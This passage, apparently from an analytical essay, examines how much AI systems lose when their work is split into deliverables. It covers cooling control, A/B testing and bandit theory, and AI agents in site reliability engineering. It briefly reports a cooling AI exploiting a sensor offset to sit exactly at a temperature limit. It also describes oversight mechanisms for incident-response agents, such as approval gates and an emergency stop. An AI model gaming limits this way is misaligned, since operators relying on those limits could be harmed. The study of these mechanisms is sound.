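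The program usually added the spread to the predicted energy use of each remaining combination and chose the one with the lowest total. Suppose the networks predicted 300 kilowatts with a spread of 20 for one option, and 305 with a spread of 5 for another. The totals would be 320 and 310, so the program would choose the second. But in 5 per cent of decisions it explored, subtracting the spread and choosing partly at random. The first option would then score 280 and the second 300, making the first the more likely choice. This was a form of probing, and the networks retrained every day on the results.

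Hand-written rules, rather than the program, chose how many chillers to run, because chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the networks' predictions covered a much shorter period.

Cooling controlled by the AI used about 9 per cent less energy than under Trane's rules at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site, while keeping to the comfort limits about as well. The AI saved more in cool weather and at low loads, when the equipment had spare capacity and there were more options to choose from. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trials, so the saving compared with an average plant might have been larger.

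The old records were one of the main difficulties. Trane's rules had kept making many of the same choices, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and load while ignoring the settings. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing an action. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as an engineer would expect. They reduced the number of inputs and eventually trained only on data from the AI's own operation, even though they had about 10 times as much data from Trane's rules.

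The constraints also caused trouble, because facility managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to write all their limits down. Some of the limits conflicted, leaving the program with no permitted action, so it handed control back to the old rules. Others prohibited actions that were routine under the old rules, and the team had to work with Trane to relax them.

Some sensors stuck, drifted or used different units from the limits set for their readings. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one, which had a limit of 45°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. This saved energy and stayed within the limit, but if the main thermometer had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm.

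The savings grew during the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes and autumn weather may all have contributed, but they had too little time to test these explanations separately.

### Whether Google used reinforcement learning

Gamble and Gao never call their cooling system for Google's data centres reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) does, but in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) declines to count it as such without a public first-hand source showing that Google used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. Rawat does count the trials by Luo and colleagues, who describe the core of their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Many of them worked at DeepMind or Google, so their description comes close to the source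 Rawat wants.

Whether the work can be split depends more on whether the system trains on the results of its own actions. The Luo system did, and Google's apparently did too. A program that learns how much energy the plant uses after its actions, then acts to reduce that use, is pursuing a result in the world. The Scientist AI proposal would exclude this kind of training, whatever it is called.

### Training before delivery or on site

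A data centre can avoid training a controller on live equipment by using one that was fully trained before installation. One reason to do so is that a single miscalculation during an experiment on a live data centre could cause a power failure (Meta, 2022). Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller trained in a physics simulator. The simulations started from real past conditions and tested different airflow settings, and the best settings became training examples.

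The finished controller has set the airflow directly in a pilot region since 2021. Meta reports that the controller reduced fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, while keeping temperatures in range. A simulator can also include weather that a site has never had, and can prepare a controller for a new building with no records.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that simulators of server rooms are hard to build and differ too much from the real rooms. They trained their controller only on operating records. As Luo and colleagues found, such records cover a narrow range of conditions because existing controllers keep conditions within that range. To compensate, Zhan and colleagues built some physics into the model, including which cooling units affect which sensors. Their controller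 adjusted fans and valves in a commercial data centre for a total of 2,000 hours and reduced cooling energy by 14 to 21 per cent without breaking any limits.

A third approach is to experiment on site. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, spent three hours randomly adjusting the fans and valves on a Google server floor, within safe limits. They used the results to build a simple model, and their controller then replanned every 30 seconds. They also built one model from a week of ordinary records, and another from three hours under a certainty-equivalent controller, which always took the action that looked best at the time.

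Each model controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. In similar conditions, the model from deliberate experiments had an average cost index of 110, compared with 118 for the model from ordinary records and 140 for the certainty-equivalent one. The order was the same for every combination of high or low server load and warmer or cooler supply water. Three hours of probing therefore produced a better model than 56 times as much ordinary data. The certainty-equivalent controller did worst even though it had tried a wider range of settings than the ordinary controllers, which is a real-world example of the learning problem that Maynard-Zhang and colleagues describe.

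This result is encouraging for splitting the work, because the random changes came from a simple rule that didn't need an AI to interpret each result. A data centre could run such an experiment itself, send the records to an AI and receive a finished controller. Lazic and colleagues kept updating their model afterwards, but only when a prediction missed by more than two standard deviations, so that uneventful data wouldn't dominate it. They add that a long-running system might need new experiments when conditions change.

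Lazic and colleagues estimate that their approach could cut the server floor's cooling costs by about 9 per cent compared with its PID controllers. The 17.9 per cent sometimes quoted in later work is the reduction in the index their controller was designed to minimise, not in cost. The PID controllers were cheaper when the supply water was cool and the server load was low.

### Liquid cooling and AI chips

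*Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's new Rubin AI servers have no fans and can use coolant as warm as 45°C. Outdoor air can often cool liquid that warm without a chiller, so choosing the number of chillers may become less important than setting pump speeds and coolant temperatures. Cooling also becomes harder to separate from the rest of the operation. NVIDIA (2026) says that these sites have to coordinate computing, power and cooling, including when coolant leaks.

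The Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee is entirely liquid-cooled. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, found that its main cooling loop ran on a nearly fixed schedule in 2023. The pumps moved about 200 kilograms of water a second from November to April, and 350 to 400 from May to October. At the median, this was 1.5 times the flow needed for safety, though the paper's abstract gives 2.9 times. Pump power rises with roughly the cube of flow, so moving 1.5 times as much water takes about 3.4 times the power.

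Jadhav and Liu used a year of readings to simulate choosing new settings every 10 minutes. In the simulation, changing only the flow saved 20.4 per cent of cooling energy, and changing the supply temperature as well raised the saving to 30.1 per cent. When they limited how fast both could change, to protect the equipment, the saving was still 27.8 per cent. Nobody has yet tried the settings on Frontier.

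Research on more capable controllers is moving quickly. *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a benchmark for reinforcement learning and AI agents in liquid cooling, and *DCoPilot* (2026) uses generative AI to adapt control policies as a data centre changes. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes using digital twins (detailed simulations) to make deployment more reliable. But the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real deployments hasn't kept up with the algorithms. Little public evidence yet shows how much such systems save at sites full of AI chips.

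### What the savings say about the loss from splitting

| System | Form of split | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Advice at every step | The same site with recommendations off | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google, 2018 | None (direct control) | Past performance | 12%, rising to about 30%, per unit of cooling |
| Luo and colleagues | None (direct control, retrained daily) | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% of plant energy |
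| Lazic and colleagues | None (direct control, model updated on site) | PID control in a different week | About 9% of server-floor cooling costs |
| Meta | Finished controller | The previous airflow control | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water |
| Zhan and colleagues | Finished controller | Existing control | 14–21% of cooling energy |
| Jadhav and Liu | Renewed plan every 10 minutes, in simulation | A nearly fixed seasonal plan | 27.8% of cooling energy |

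Readers can't use the last column to rank the forms of split, because the sites, baselines and measures all differ. Meta's 20 per cent, for instance, covers only fans, while the Luo figures cover the whole chiller plant. In every row except the last, the AI replaced or guided controls that already used feedback, so those figures don't include any loss from running an open-loop plan.

The Frontier study comes closest to measuring how much is lost without frequent feedback. If its model is right, updating the settings every 10 minutes uses up to 27.8 per cent less energy than a good seasonal plan. The true saving would be lower, because Frontier's pumps ran faster than necessary and a better seasonal plan could have saved some of that energy without feedback. Jadhav and Liu also calculate that 92.4 per cent of the possible saving remains when there are limits on how fast settings can change.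 This calculation has the same form as retained share, but it measures the effect of slow equipment, not of slow or infrequent decisions.

The Meta and Zhan results show that a finished controller can beat existing controls in a real data centre without learning there, but not how much more it would have saved by continuing to learn. Lazic and colleagues provide a partial answer. Their controller built from ordinary records had a cost index 7 per cent higher than the one built from experiments. This difference is an estimate of the loss from skipping the experiment, based on about a day of operation for each controller.

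For advice, the loss remains unmeasured, because neither of Google's accounts includes a trial that alternated advice with direct control.

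## A/B testing

A data centre needs new cooling settings every few minutes, but each decision about improving a website has to wait until thousands of people have reacted to a change. Suppose an online shop has 100,000 visitors a day, and 5 per cent of them buy something. The shop shows its delivery charge only at the checkout, and an employee suggests showing it on every product page. To find out whether this helps, the shop can run an A/B test. It shows the old pages (version A) to a random half of its visitors and the new pages (version B) to the rest, then compares how many people in each group buy. Because the split is random, a holiday or a rival's sale affects both groups about equally.

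| Step | What happens in the shop | Can an AI deliver it as a finished output? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone proposes showing the delivery charge earlier | Yes, as a written proposal |
| Variant | Someone writes the code for version B | Yes, as a program |
| Metric | The shop decides to count the share of visitors who buy | Yes, as a definition |
| Random allocation | Software assigns each visitor to A or B | Yes, as a program |
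| Waiting | Visitors use the site for two weeks | No |
| Reading | An analyst compares the two groups | Yes, as an analysis of a fixed set of results |
| Decision | The shop launches B or keeps A | Yes, as a recommendation |
| Next idea | Someone uses the results to propose another change | Yes, once the results are in |

Every part of an A/B test can be a deliverable except the wait for results, because nobody can write down in advance how visitors will respond. The job is already close to a renewed plan, with the plan renewed after each test.

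Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a simple formula for the number of users that each version needs:

n = 16σ²/δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. A test of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of size δ at the usual threshold, a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally good.

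To detect a rise from 5 to 5.5 per cent, the shop needs 30,400 visitors per version, which takes less than a day. To detect a rise from 5 to 5.1 per cent, it needs 760,000 per version, which takes about 15 days. If a person then takes a day to read the analysis and approve the decision, the cycle lasts 16 days instead of 15, so Gwern's objection that human approval slows everything down is weak here.

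### How often ideas work

The record of large companies suggests that the shop can't skip the waiting by relying on its staff to tell good ideas from bad ones. Kohavi and colleagues collected published estimates of the share of ideas that improved the measure each company cared about. They also calculated how many apparent successes would be false at each success rate.

| Company | Ideas that work | Apparent successes that are false |
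|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% |

These figures are rough, since the companies may count successes differently. The rates tend to be lower for products that people have already spent years improving. In an interview excerpted by Lenny Distilled, Kohavi, who worked at both Microsoft and Airbnb, gives this as the reason a larger share of ideas failed at Bing than at Microsoft as a whole.

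The false successes come from luck. Suppose Airbnb's search team tests 1,000 ideas, of which 80 work. Properly sized tests detect 64 of those 80. Of the 920 ideas that don't work, about 2.5 per cent, or 23, will appear to help by chance. The team then sees 87 successes, and 23 of them, or 26 per cent, are false.

According to Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021), Microsoft found that about a third of its ideas had positive results, a third had no effect and a third had negative results. Suppose a company has 30 such ideas, and each good one raises sales by 1 per cent while each bad one lowers them by 1 per cent. If it launches all 30 without testing, the gains and losses cancel out. If it tests them and launches only the 10 good ones, sales rise by about 10 per cent, and the whole gain comes from feedback.

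According to an interview published by the testing company AB Tasty, Kohavi's team at Airbnb tested 250 ideas for search, and the 20 that helped raised bookings per visitor by 6 per cent in total. If the other 230 had lowered bookings by an average of 0.026 per cent each, launching all 250 would have cancelled the gain. A test of ordinary size could not detect a loss that small from a single idea.

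### What testing was worth to start-ups

In *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019) estimated what companies gain by adopting A/B testing. They followed 35,918 start-ups for 173 weeks from April 2015, using records of which software each website ran and estimates of its weekly page views. About 17 per cent of the start-ups used an A/B testing tool at some point.

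Start-ups that used A/B testing tools had 280 per cent more page views than those that didn't, but most of this gap reflected which companies chose to test. When Koning and colleagues compared each company with its own past, the gap fell to 46 per cent. Allowing for other new software, which companies often adopt along with testing tools, reduced the estimate to 11.8 per cent, and allowing for each company's growth trend as well reduced it to 8.5 per cent. The gain took about a year to appear.

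Start-ups that adopted testing also launched 9 to 18 per cent more products. The share of weeks with more than 100,000 page views rose by 1.4 percentage points, but the share with no page views also rose, by 0.7 points. After adopting a testing tool, younger start-ups were more likely to fail and older ones were more likely to grow large. Koning and colleagues interpret the failures partly as a benefit, because a founder who learns early that nothing works can move on.

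The study was observational, so a start-up might, for example, have both adopted testing and grown faster because it hired a good product manager. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, the version published in a journal in 2022, reports that performance improved by 30 to 100 per cent after a year of A/B testing.

Neither figure measures the full value of feedback, because start-ups without testing tools could still watch their sales, read complaints and change their products. The study compares start-ups that had formal experiments with start-ups that had only informal feedback. A company that launched a year of changes without looking at the results would probably do much worse than either group.

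### How many rounds are enough

If an AI delivers one analysis per round, the shop needs to know how many rounds to pay for. Mathematicians study this question as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, and each choice reveals only the reward of the chosen option. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time:

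R = sum over all users of (μ* − μ(chosen)),

where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(chosen) is that of the option the user received. If version B sells to 5.1 per cent of visitors and version A to 5 per cent, each visitor who sees A costs the shop 0.001 purchases on average. Showing A to 500,000 people costs 500 purchases.

A fully adaptive program updates its choice after every visitor. With T visitors, its worst-case regret grows roughly as the square root of T. Gwern cites bandit programs as an example of how much adaptive methods can gain over fixed ones. But a shop can also adapt in batches, reading the results only at the end of each batch and then deciding what to show in the next. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, worked out the cost for two options, and Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*,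 extended the result to any number. With M batches, worst-case regret grows roughly as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

For a million visitors, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives these values:

| Batches | Visitors seen by the end of each batch | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000; 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 | 2,700 |
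| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 | 1,600 |
| One per visitor | Every visitor | 1,000 |

With two batches, the shop runs one test and then launches. It tests both versions on n of its T visitors and shows the apparent winner to everyone else. If one version is far worse, the shop can lose about n purchases during the test. If the versions differ by only about 1/√n, the test will often pick the wrong one, and the shop then loses about T/√n purchases after the launch. With T = 1,000,000, a test on 1,000 visitors risks losing about 32,000 purchases after the launch, while a test on 100,000 risks losing about 100,000 during the test. The two risks are equal at n = 10,000, where each is about 10,000 purchases.

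One test followed by a launch keeps about 99 per cent of the advantage of full adaptivity, but that percentage looks high because the alternative is so bad, as with the unstable system in the worked example. Worst-case regret is a more informative measure. It is about ten times that of full adaptivity with one test before launch, and only 1.6 times with three.

Gao and colleagues also prove that on the order of log log T batches are enough to match the fully adaptive rate. With base-2 logarithms, log log T is 4.3 for a million visitors and 4.9 for a billion. Choosing the size of each batch based on earlier results brings almost no improvement. An AI could therefore deliver the whole schedule of readings in advance, but someone would still have to act on each reading.

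A schedule that does well in the worst case can still lose sales unnecessarily in easier ones. If version B is broken and sells nothing, a fully adaptive program may abandon it after a few hundred visitors, but the two-batch schedule shows it to 5,000. The shop needs noticeably more batches, on the order of log T, to come close to the best possible regret for both large and small differences. An automatic rule that stops a test when sales collapse would handle the most obvious cases without involving the AI.

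Sometimes the options share features. For example, a shop might test combinations of three headlines, four pictures and two prices, so a result for one combination also gives information about the others. Ren, Jin and Xu (2024), in *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits*, study problems in which the features' effects add up. They prove that three is the smallest number of batches that can achieve the lowest possible regret as the number of users grows without limit.

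### When users change or influence each other

These results assume that each option's average reward stays the same. Suppose version B is better by 0.01 purchases per visitor, but A becomes better by the same amount halfway through the million visitors. A shop that has settled on B will lose about 5,000 purchases, and the loss will grow in proportion to the number of visitors. Extra batches help only if some come late, and in the three-batch schedule the last reading comes after just 139,000 visitors. If tastes change, the shop has to keep testing, at intervals that depend on how fast tastes change.

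The usual formulas also assume that visitors respond independently. If 10,000 visitors come from 100 offices where colleagues copy each other's purchases, their responses may contain little more information than those of 100 independent people. The formulas will then make the test look far more precise than it is.

Even with stable and independent users, the shop may not know how hard its problem is. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) studies personalised choices, where the better version can depend on a visitor's known characteristics, such as age. The problem is harder when the two versions are nearly tied for many visitors. A program that updates after every visitor can adjust to the difficulty as it learns, and its regret grows no faster than if it had known the difficulty in advance. With few batches, the planner has to choose their sizes before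 learning how hard the problem is.

Jiang and Ma's formula shows how large this penalty can be. In the simplest case, purchase rates vary smoothly with one characteristic. With a million visitors and two batches, regret can then be about 28 times that of a planner who has the same number of batches but knows the difficulty. With three batches, the ratio can be about four. These figures again ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The penalty disappears once the number of batches exceeds the order of log log T, so a few more rounds help a lot here too.

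All these theorems assume a fixed list of options. The shop can use them to calculate how many readings it needs to choose between two pages, but not how many it needs to think of a third page that nobody would have proposed without seeing the results for the first two.

### Can a prediction replace the test?

An AI that could predict how visitors will respond would let the shop choose a version without waiting for test results. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicted the conclusions of field experiments with an average accuracy of 78 per cent. The system was right nearly every time on 71 per cent of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on another 18 per cent, so a shop would need to know which group its own question fell into.

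Accuracy also means little without a baseline. At Airbnb Search, someone who rejected every idea would be right 92 per cent of the time but would never improve anything. Published collections of A/B tests have the opposite bias, because people prefer to publish their successes. Dooskin (2026) estimates in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* that always choosing the new version would be right in about 75 to 85 per cent of those tests.

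Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI evaluations of web pages, which makes its mostly negative results more convincing. The study showed screenshots from 330 real A/B tests to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and asked which version had won. It scored the answers with Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

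A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored 0.141, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.034 to 0.248. But many of the recorded winners came from tests whose results were not statistically significant. On the significant tests alone, the model scored 0.108, with an interval from −0.049 to 0.264. That interval includes 0, so the model may have done no better than chance.

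The model seems to have learned the same conventional wisdom as the people who design web pages. Fifteen experts who judged the tests often agreed with each other (kappa 0.53), but their agreement with the real results was about zero. In a separate contest, more than 200 professionals averaged 29 per cent on eight tests, no better than chance.

Results looked more promising when the model gave only answers it was confident about. When it answered just under half of the questions, its kappa on the significant tests rose to 0.311. But the study had tried several confidence thresholds, and a follow-up on new tests didn't confirm the improvement. There, the model's repeated votes were unanimous on 33 tests, and 25 of those verdicts (76 per cent) were correct. Always choosing the new version would have scored 94 per cent, because it had won 31 of the 33. The model's kappa was −0.10, but 33 cases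 are too few to confirm or rule out some skill.

Newer models may do better, although Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable and expensive model, did no better than Flash in a direct comparison. Even a modest predictor could help choose which ideas to test. Suppose 10 out of 100 ideas are good, and a predictor selects 50 of the 100, including seven of the good ones. The success rate rises from 10 to 14 per cent and the shop runs half as many tests, but it loses three good ideas. That trade-off makes more sense for a shop that is short of visitors to test on than for one that is short of ideas.

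Language models can also play the part of customers. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify (2026), examines when such simulated users can stand in for people. The simulated responses don't have to match human ones exactly if researchers can calibrate them against human results. Two conditions must hold. First, once the simulated response is known, knowing which version a person saw must not improve the prediction of that person's response. Second, the relationship between simulated and human responses must carry over from the calibration data to the new test. A new kind of page could easily break the second condition, and Persson and colleagues recommend pilot studies with people as a check. They add that long-term outcomes make the problem harder.

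A company can also combine simulated users with real ones. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) uses predictions to make human tests more precise, because replacing real users entirely faces fundamental problems. The benefit depends on the correlation between predictions and responses. With a standard statistical adjustment, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the number of visitors needed by about a quarter, shortening the shop's 15-day test to about 11 days.

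### AI agents that run experiments

Several companies now use AI for most of the cycle but return control to people at different points. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system for improving recommendations that finds evidence, proposes changes, writes the code and evaluates the results on stored data. It then packages the promising candidates for people to review. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on a large platform. AI agents used stored data to improve a recommendation model, while people set the objective, reviewed the final model and controlled the live experiment. Search volume rose 0.23 per cent in the live test. Both systems work through many rounds on stored data before handing over a finished candidate.

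Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, lets its AI run more of the cycle. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system of agents that proposes changes, writes the code, runs live A/B tests and uses the results to choose the next changes. People review its proposals, and a change can't go ahead if it harms certain protected measures. In three weeks, the system turned 374 ideas into 10 changes that were ready to launch, and users' time in the app rose by 0.561 per cent. This success rate of 2.7 per cent isn't comparable with Airbnb's 8 per cent, because AgentX discards many ideas before the live test.

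A second Kuaishou system concentrates on learning from one live test to the next. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, explain that an experienced engineer often needs several hours to analyse a typical experiment and choose the next settings. Their agent compares each new result with earlier versions, then either adjusts the current strategy or replaces it. It scores each version by

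U = weighted gains in the main measures − λ × weighted losses in the protected measures,

where λ sets how heavily a loss counts. In a live deployment in the app's shopping service, the agent raised the value of sales by 4.829 per cent without lowering any protected measure.

*AgentX* argues that this kind of work has to be "closed-loop rather than one-shot", because the real results arrive late and business aims change. Jiang and colleagues similarly criticise systems that give only one recommendation. These are good reasons to use results from live tests, but they don't show that the AI has to run the tests. After each round, a person could give the AI a file of results and ask for the next candidate. For the shop, this would add about a day to a 15-day cycle. The main saving *AgentX* describes is in engineers' time, because agents can develop many ideas at once. A company could get most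 of that benefit from deliverables.

Handing over results would be a bigger burden on a platform that can finish a test in hours or runs hundreds of tests at once. The 4.829 per cent gain doesn't show how much of the improvement came after the first recommendation. To find out, Kuaishou could launch the agent's first strategy for some users and its final one for others, and compare both with the original.

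Agents could eventually run the feedback loop without separate tests. In *CORAL* (2026), an agent interacts continually with a live recommendation system, making changes, observing their effects and adapting. According to *CORAL*, researchers have paid comparatively little attention to this arrangement. Work done this way would be harder to split, because there would be no natural point to hand over a finished piece.

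### How the tests go wrong

Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good makes a false positive more likely. Suppose the shop checks a useless change every day for ten days and stops if the p-value falls below 0.05. It will find a "significant" difference about 19 per cent of the time, not 5 per cent. An AI that receives only the final results can't tell whether this has happened, so the file should state the planned length of the test and how often the shop checked the results.

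Very small tests cause similar trouble. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors responded to the old page and 12 of 75 to the new one, an apparent improvement of 337 per cent. Detecting a 10 per cent improvement would have taken about 41,600 visitors per version. They calculate a 63 per cent probability that the result was false, even if a third of all ideas work. When a small test does find a real effect, the measured effect is usually too large. One warning sign is that the gains from separate tests add up to much more than the company's actual growth. The simplest check is to repeat any test with a surprising result. In a comment on *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi says Airbnb's search team used a stricter threshold of 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10.

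Novelty can also produce a temporary gain. Regular customers may click on a new button because they haven't seen it before. The effect then shrinks from week to week and is missing among first-time visitors, for whom the whole site is new. The AI can't detect this pattern from a single average for the whole test, so it needs daily results for new and returning visitors separately.

Interference occurs when one group's behaviour affects the other group. Suppose a site has 1,000 concert tickets and would normally sell 500 to each half of its visitors. Version B makes buying faster, so its group gets 600 tickets and the other group gets the remaining 400. The test shows a 50 per cent advantage for B, but the site would still sell only 1,000 tickets if it launched B for everyone. The sign of interference here is that total sales don't rise during the test. The site could avoid the problem by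 assigning whole concerts to A or B, although it would then have far fewer independent observations.

The hardest failure to detect is a metric that rises while the company's real aim suffers. A shop that sends twice as many emails may get more purchases this month but lose subscribers for years. In the Lenny Distilled excerpt, Kohavi says the main metric should causally predict a customer's lifetime value. Few short tests can measure that value directly. A substitute measure, such as time in an app, may rise because people enjoy the app more or because they take longer to find what they want.

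Protected measures help only with harms that somebody thought to measure. An AI that improves the same metric round after round may cause harms that nobody measured, whether or not it runs the tests itself. To detect these, the shop could keep a small random group of customers on the old version for six months after each launch. If the new version wins on purchases in the first fortnight but customers on the old version later come back more often and complain less, the shop has been improving the wrong metric.

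## Operating live infrastructure

The online shop can wait two weeks for a test result, but it needs to fix a broken checkout right away. At 5,000 purchases a day, it loses about 3.5 purchases for every minute customers can't pay. Large online services therefore keep an engineer on call to respond when monitoring software raises an alert. The engineer changes something, watches whether the errors stop, and tries something else if they don't. Google calls this kind of work site reliability engineering, or SRE.

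### An outage step by step

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage at Google in which an alert reaches Ramón, the engineer on call. Google's engineers typically have five minutes to acknowledge an alert. They first try to mitigate the outage, which means ending the harm to users even if nobody knows the cause yet. They usually pick from a short list of standard measures, such as restarting the program, going back to its previous version, sending users to other machines or adding capacity.

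Ramón uses an assistant built on Google's Gemini model. It collects the details of the alert, searches the logs and recommends a restart. Ramón approves, but the restart fails. The assistant finds that other programs on the same group of machines are healthy, so the fault probably lies in the service's own code or settings. Ramón points it to the recent changes, and in under two minutes it finds an error in a configuration update. It writes a correction, which Ramón reviews and submits, and the service recovers. Afterwards the assistant drafts a postmortem, a report on what went wrong and how to stop it happening again.

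An engineer could send the logs to an AI that has no access to the service and get back a diagnosis, a proposed fix or a postmortem. All three are deliverables, in the form of a document or a piece of code. The lack of access doesn't make the postmortem any worse, because the outage is over by the time anyone writes it.

The rest of the job is a loop, which a good first diagnosis can shorten. The faulty update was already in place at 11:00, so the assistant could in principle have found it before anyone tried a restart. But searching takes time while users wait, and a restart quickly shows whether a simple remedy is enough. Even after a perfect diagnosis, someone has to check that the fix worked. A proposed fix can also go out of date within minutes. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas point out that going back to an earlier version is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving new settings.

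### What Google has measured

Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, divide the automation of this work at Google into five levels.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves an action | Who carries it out | Who handles problems that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
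| L3 | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person |
| L4 | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

L1 is advisory mode. At L2, a person still approves each action but no longer carries it out, the step that Google's data-centre operators found too laborious. L3 is direct control for specified kinds of incident, and L4 extends direct control to unfamiliar incidents that may take several attempts to resolve.

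Google has enough incidents to run A/B tests on its engineers' working methods. In one test, an AI gave engineers a single likely cause for each incident and suggested how to verify it. This cut the mean time to mitigate by 10 per cent, although people still made every decision. If the shop's outages lasted 30 minutes on average, the same cut would save about ten purchases per outage. The test isolates the value of a deliverable unusually well because it changed only the information engineers had.

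Google reports a larger cut, roughly 44 per cent, from its investigation dashboards. For each incident, a program builds a page showing the relevant graphs, similar past incidents and the results of automatic checks. This figure is harder to interpret because it covers only the incidents that the dashboards support, which may be easier than the rest, and because Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say that it came from an A/B test. Engineers can also start some repairs directly from the dashboard, so the gain doesn't come from information alone.

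AI Operator, an agent that is the first to respond to alerts, goes further. It investigates, chooses a mitigation, and carries it out without approval if the incident is minor. A person has to approve its suggestion for critical operations. After applying a mitigation, it waits for a set period. If the alert clears, it stops. If not, it investigates again and chooses a different mitigation. Google counts this as L3, although trying again after a failure is part of its definition of L4. When AI Operator can't find the cause, it passes the incident to a person with a record of everything it has tried.

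AI Operator can't change a live service directly. It sends each request to Actus, a separate control program that does a trial run, checks that the action concerns an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions. If the risk looks unusually high, Actus requires a person to approve the action, even if the agent would normally act alone. Engineers can stop all the agents' actions at once with an emergency control.

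The agent has worked on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figure for the time it saves by acting alone. As a rough estimate, suppose the AI has a proposal ready two minutes after an alert, while the engineer takes five minutes to respond to the alert and one more to approve the proposal. Acting alone would then save four minutes on the first attempt, or about 14 purchases for the shop. It would save less on the second attempt, because the engineer would already be at the screen. Direct control is therefore probably most useful at the start of an incident and for problems that a standard measure will fix.

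A shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser, also titled *AI in SRE*, lists the principles behind these agents. One is that AI systems need continuous access to production data to make correct decisions. This is a good reason not to give the AI only a single file of logs from the start of an incident, but an engineer could still send it a new file after each attempt. Another is that Google doesn't need to replace processes that ordinary automation already handles well.

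### About sixty faults in an hour

Most tests of AI agents give them one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on many overlapping faults. An agent looked after a working online application made up of 11, 20 or 41 small services while simulated customers used it. Another program introduced about 60 faults over 60 minutes, at a rate that rose fourfold, then introduced none for 30 minutes. Some faults were code changes that had passed the usual tests. Others were wrong settings or failures such as a broken network connection. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the program removed it, and on average about six were active at once.

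Every 120 seconds, the benchmark restarted the agent with the full history of alerts and its own saved notes, and gave it up to 110 seconds to investigate and act. Nobody told the agent when a fault began, and it had to work out from the alerts which symptoms belonged together. Depending on the application, between 39 and 76 per cent of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

The score follows each fault through three stages:

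score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average of (a + ab + abc)/3 over all faults.

Here a is 1 if the agent linked at least one of the fault's alerts to the right incident, b is 1 if it also named the exact service and component at fault, and c is 1 if it repaired the fault before the program removed it. Otherwise each is 0. If the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, d is 1, which halves the score. An agent that correctly diagnosed every fault but repaired none would score 67.

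Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, mostly with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows seven of them. User harm is the number of requests that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds, as a percentage of the same count when nobody intervened.

| Method | How it works | Score (Kimi, Luna) | User harm (Kimi, Luna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Rules group the alerts, then the model makes one plan per round | 41.3, 31.3 | 92%, 85% |
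| Runbook | A fixed table links each alert to an action, with no model | 33.5 | 111% |
| ORBIT | The model works step by step and keeps detailed records between rounds | 25.6, 25.9 | 93%, 99% |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using tools | 25.4, 16.3 | 87%, 101% |
| RAG | The model groups the alerts and makes one plan per round | 23.5, 8.2 | 151%, 94% |
| Claude Code | A coding agent works step by step | 13.4, 14.3 | 103%, 81% |
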